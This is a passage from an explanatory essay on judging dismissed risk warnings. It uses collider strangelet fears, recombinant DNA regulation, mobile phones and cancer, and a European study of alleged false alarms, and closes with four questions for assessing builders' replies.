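Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

Serious flaws in scientific work are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals checked them as closely as the top journals do. The strangelet argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a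 reaction involving one form of lithium.

Somebody did later find a flaw in the case for Brookhaven's collider. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since everyone left to consider the question would have the same evidence. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. (For the same reason, the physicists can't take much credit for the fact that we are still here.)

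The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from CERN's collider, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it.

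There is at least a partial argument that the builders were right, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make the thing dangerous. Even if the Moon turned out to be irrelevant as evidence, a dangerous strangelet would still require all four unlikely conditions to hold. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the one flaw that came to light, and the estimated risk was still tiny. CERN's safety argument also has three layers, so a mistake in one needn't affect the others, though a deep error about gravity could affect more than one.

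The physicists were probably right to go ahead, but some of them overstated their certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

Few other builders can use the cosmic-ray argument, because most of their products, including language models, have no natural counterpart that has existed for billions of years.

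### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The best-known early warning came from the people doing the work. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They feared that an altered strain might escape and spread, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

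In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned a few experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. The levels ran from P1, little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Some work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

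That summer, Harvard's plans for a special laboratory alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, while The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says it covered all recombinant DNA research and that the council later extended it.

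The council also set up a review board of local residents. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. Working like a jury, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25, and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize, was still opposed when the board reported (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

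In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had led the campaign against the research, but he voted for them too. Among other things, the ordinance required each institution to write a manual of its procedures.

The NIH began to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment. Some evidence supported the change. Government scientists had put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* inside a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory and given the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The standard laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut.

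No known epidemic has come from the kind of recombinant organism that Berg's group worried about. But the lack of one while the rules were strict is very weak evidence that the fear was baseless, because we would also expect no epidemic if the precautions worked.

The years after the NIH relaxed the rules are better evidence. If strict containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have followed when it ended. If laboratories made a million altered strains under the looser rules and none caused an outbreak, the chance of an outbreak was probably below 3 in a million per strain, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

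But the clean record comes mostly from ordinary experiments. The NIH relaxed the rules for work it had come to think safe and kept them for some of the rest, such as experiments with genes for very potent toxins. The record is therefore much weaker evidence about the experiments that worried Berg's group most.

The precautions were probably unnecessary for most of the work, but nobody knew that in 1974. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter and soon regretted it. His objection to the delay had some merit, but the delay was short and gave scientists time to find out which precautions they needed. By 1977 the biologists had good grounds for rejecting a complete ban. They had themselves identified the dangerous experiments, stopped doing them, and argued their case before a nurse and a clerk, whose verdict still looks sensible.

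### Mobile phones and brain cancer

People have worried since the 1990s that radio waves from mobile phones might cause brain tumours. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed this radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because two large studies had linked phone use to glioma, a type of brain tumour, and to a tumour of the hearing nerve.

*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 articles covering people in 22 countries. Mobile phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop glioma, a type of brain tumour, with a plausible range of 0.89 to 1.13. Glioma affects very roughly 6 people in 100,000 each year, so even the top of that range would mean less than one extra case per 100,000 people a year. The risk did not rise among people who had used phones for ten years or more.

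Some of the individual studies had found much larger risks. People with a brain tumour may overestimate how much they used to phone, which could produce such a result. National cancer rates also didn't visibly rise as mobile phones spread, as they would have if the larger risks had been real.

The researchers had only "moderate" certainty in their answer. Microwave News (2024) points out that many of them have close ties to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, whose exposure guidelines many countries follow. Karipidis is the commission's vice chair, so he has some stake in those limits being safe, but that can't have affected national cancer rates. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* says a companion review left out about 99.5% of the relevant research, but that review was about chemical stress in cells.

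France's health agency has since reviewed research published between 2013 and 2024 and found no relationship between this radiation and cancer, according to ARPANSA's *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026). Some experiments have found more brain and heart tumours in male rats exposed to strong fields for hours a day, which is one reason for scientists to keep studying the question. The "possibly carcinogenic" label still stands, and the cancer agency plans to reconsider it by 2029 (KEMF, 2026).

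Phone makers who said in the 1990s that their products didn't cause brain cancer were probably right, but they couldn't have known it then, because hardly anyone had used a mobile phone for ten years.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. The editors of the agency's first volume had invited industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They then compared each case with scientific reviews, giving priority to reviews by international bodies.

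A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The table shows how many of the 88 cases received each label.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
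| Critics of the regulation had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977 the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind these cancers probably doesn't operate in people. The other false alarms were about irradiated food (which American regulators were long reluctant to allow), a plant disease that did not return in force in 1971, and the swine flu of 1976. After a swine flu outbreak at an army base, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated and some developed a rare nerve disease.

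Four out of 88 seems like strong evidence that regulators seldom overreact, especially since the list came largely from people who thought they often did, but the study's criteria are disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in the original journal version could label a risk "real" without any proof of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

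The definition also leaves out some famous mistakes. The MMR scare was false, and it led British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.

The makers of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, were right to reject claims that it deformed babies. Its first maker, Richardson-Merrell, had a bad record, having tried to sell thalidomide in America. The company's successor withdrew Bendectin in 1983 because of lawsuits, but large studies found that it did not cause deformities, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. William McBride had been right about thalidomide, but he was wrong when he testified against Bendectin. An Australian tribunal later found that he had falsified results from experiments with another drug on pregnant rabbits.

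Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", meaning real dangers that governments failed to act on. Their count can't support the comparison, because they did not apply the same process to a list of alleged false negatives. Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, and found that 13 out of 31 were mistaken.

### Judging a dismissal before the outcome is known

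Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more often than those from an official or a campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference. Mazur had only 31 cases, so the source of a warning is a rough guide at best, and it would have counted against Rachel Carson, who had no research post.

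People can also judge the builder's reply. The table applies four questions to replies from builders.

| | Brookhaven, 1999 | Gene-splicing researchers, 1976–77 | Grünenthal on nerve damage, 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the reply address the claim?** | Yes | Yes | No, it denied having heard of any cases |
| **Was the analysis published?** | Yes | Yes | There was none to publish |
| **Did people without a stake review it?** | Only partly | Yes, in Cambridge | No |
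| **Did the builder say what would change its mind?** | Partly, by listing what a dangerous strangelet would need | Partly, since new evidence could change the rules | No |

These three cases are too few to test the questions, and it is easy to choose good questions when the outcomes are already known. Builders can also do well on any of the questions and still be wrong to dismiss a warning.

The Atomic Energy Commission's scientists had a good answer to Ernest Sternglass's claim about infant deaths, but it did not show that the radiation limit was low enough. When a builder answers one critic in detail, it is worth checking whether another critic has a stronger case that the reply does not address.

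Publishing an analysis lets other people find its mistakes, but they may not look, or may take years. The Brookhaven argument was public from the start, but the collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw.

Reviewers without a stake may not know enough to spot an error. Cambridge Day says the scientists who wanted to go ahead had the data on their side and the more polished argument. If they had been wrong but just as polished, a jury of residents might still have believed them. The people best able to catch a mistake often work in the field, as the Brookhaven reviewers did, so it helps to have both experts in the field and reviewers without a stake.

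Finally, a builder can name a condition that would be met only after the damage was done. Phone makers could have promised to redesign their products if brain cancer rates rose, but a tumour may take ten years or more to appear, and by then billions of people would have phones. If the battery engineer promises to recall the pack after three house fires, he has said what would change his mind, but he would do better to test a pack in the cold chamber and promise a recall if it fails.
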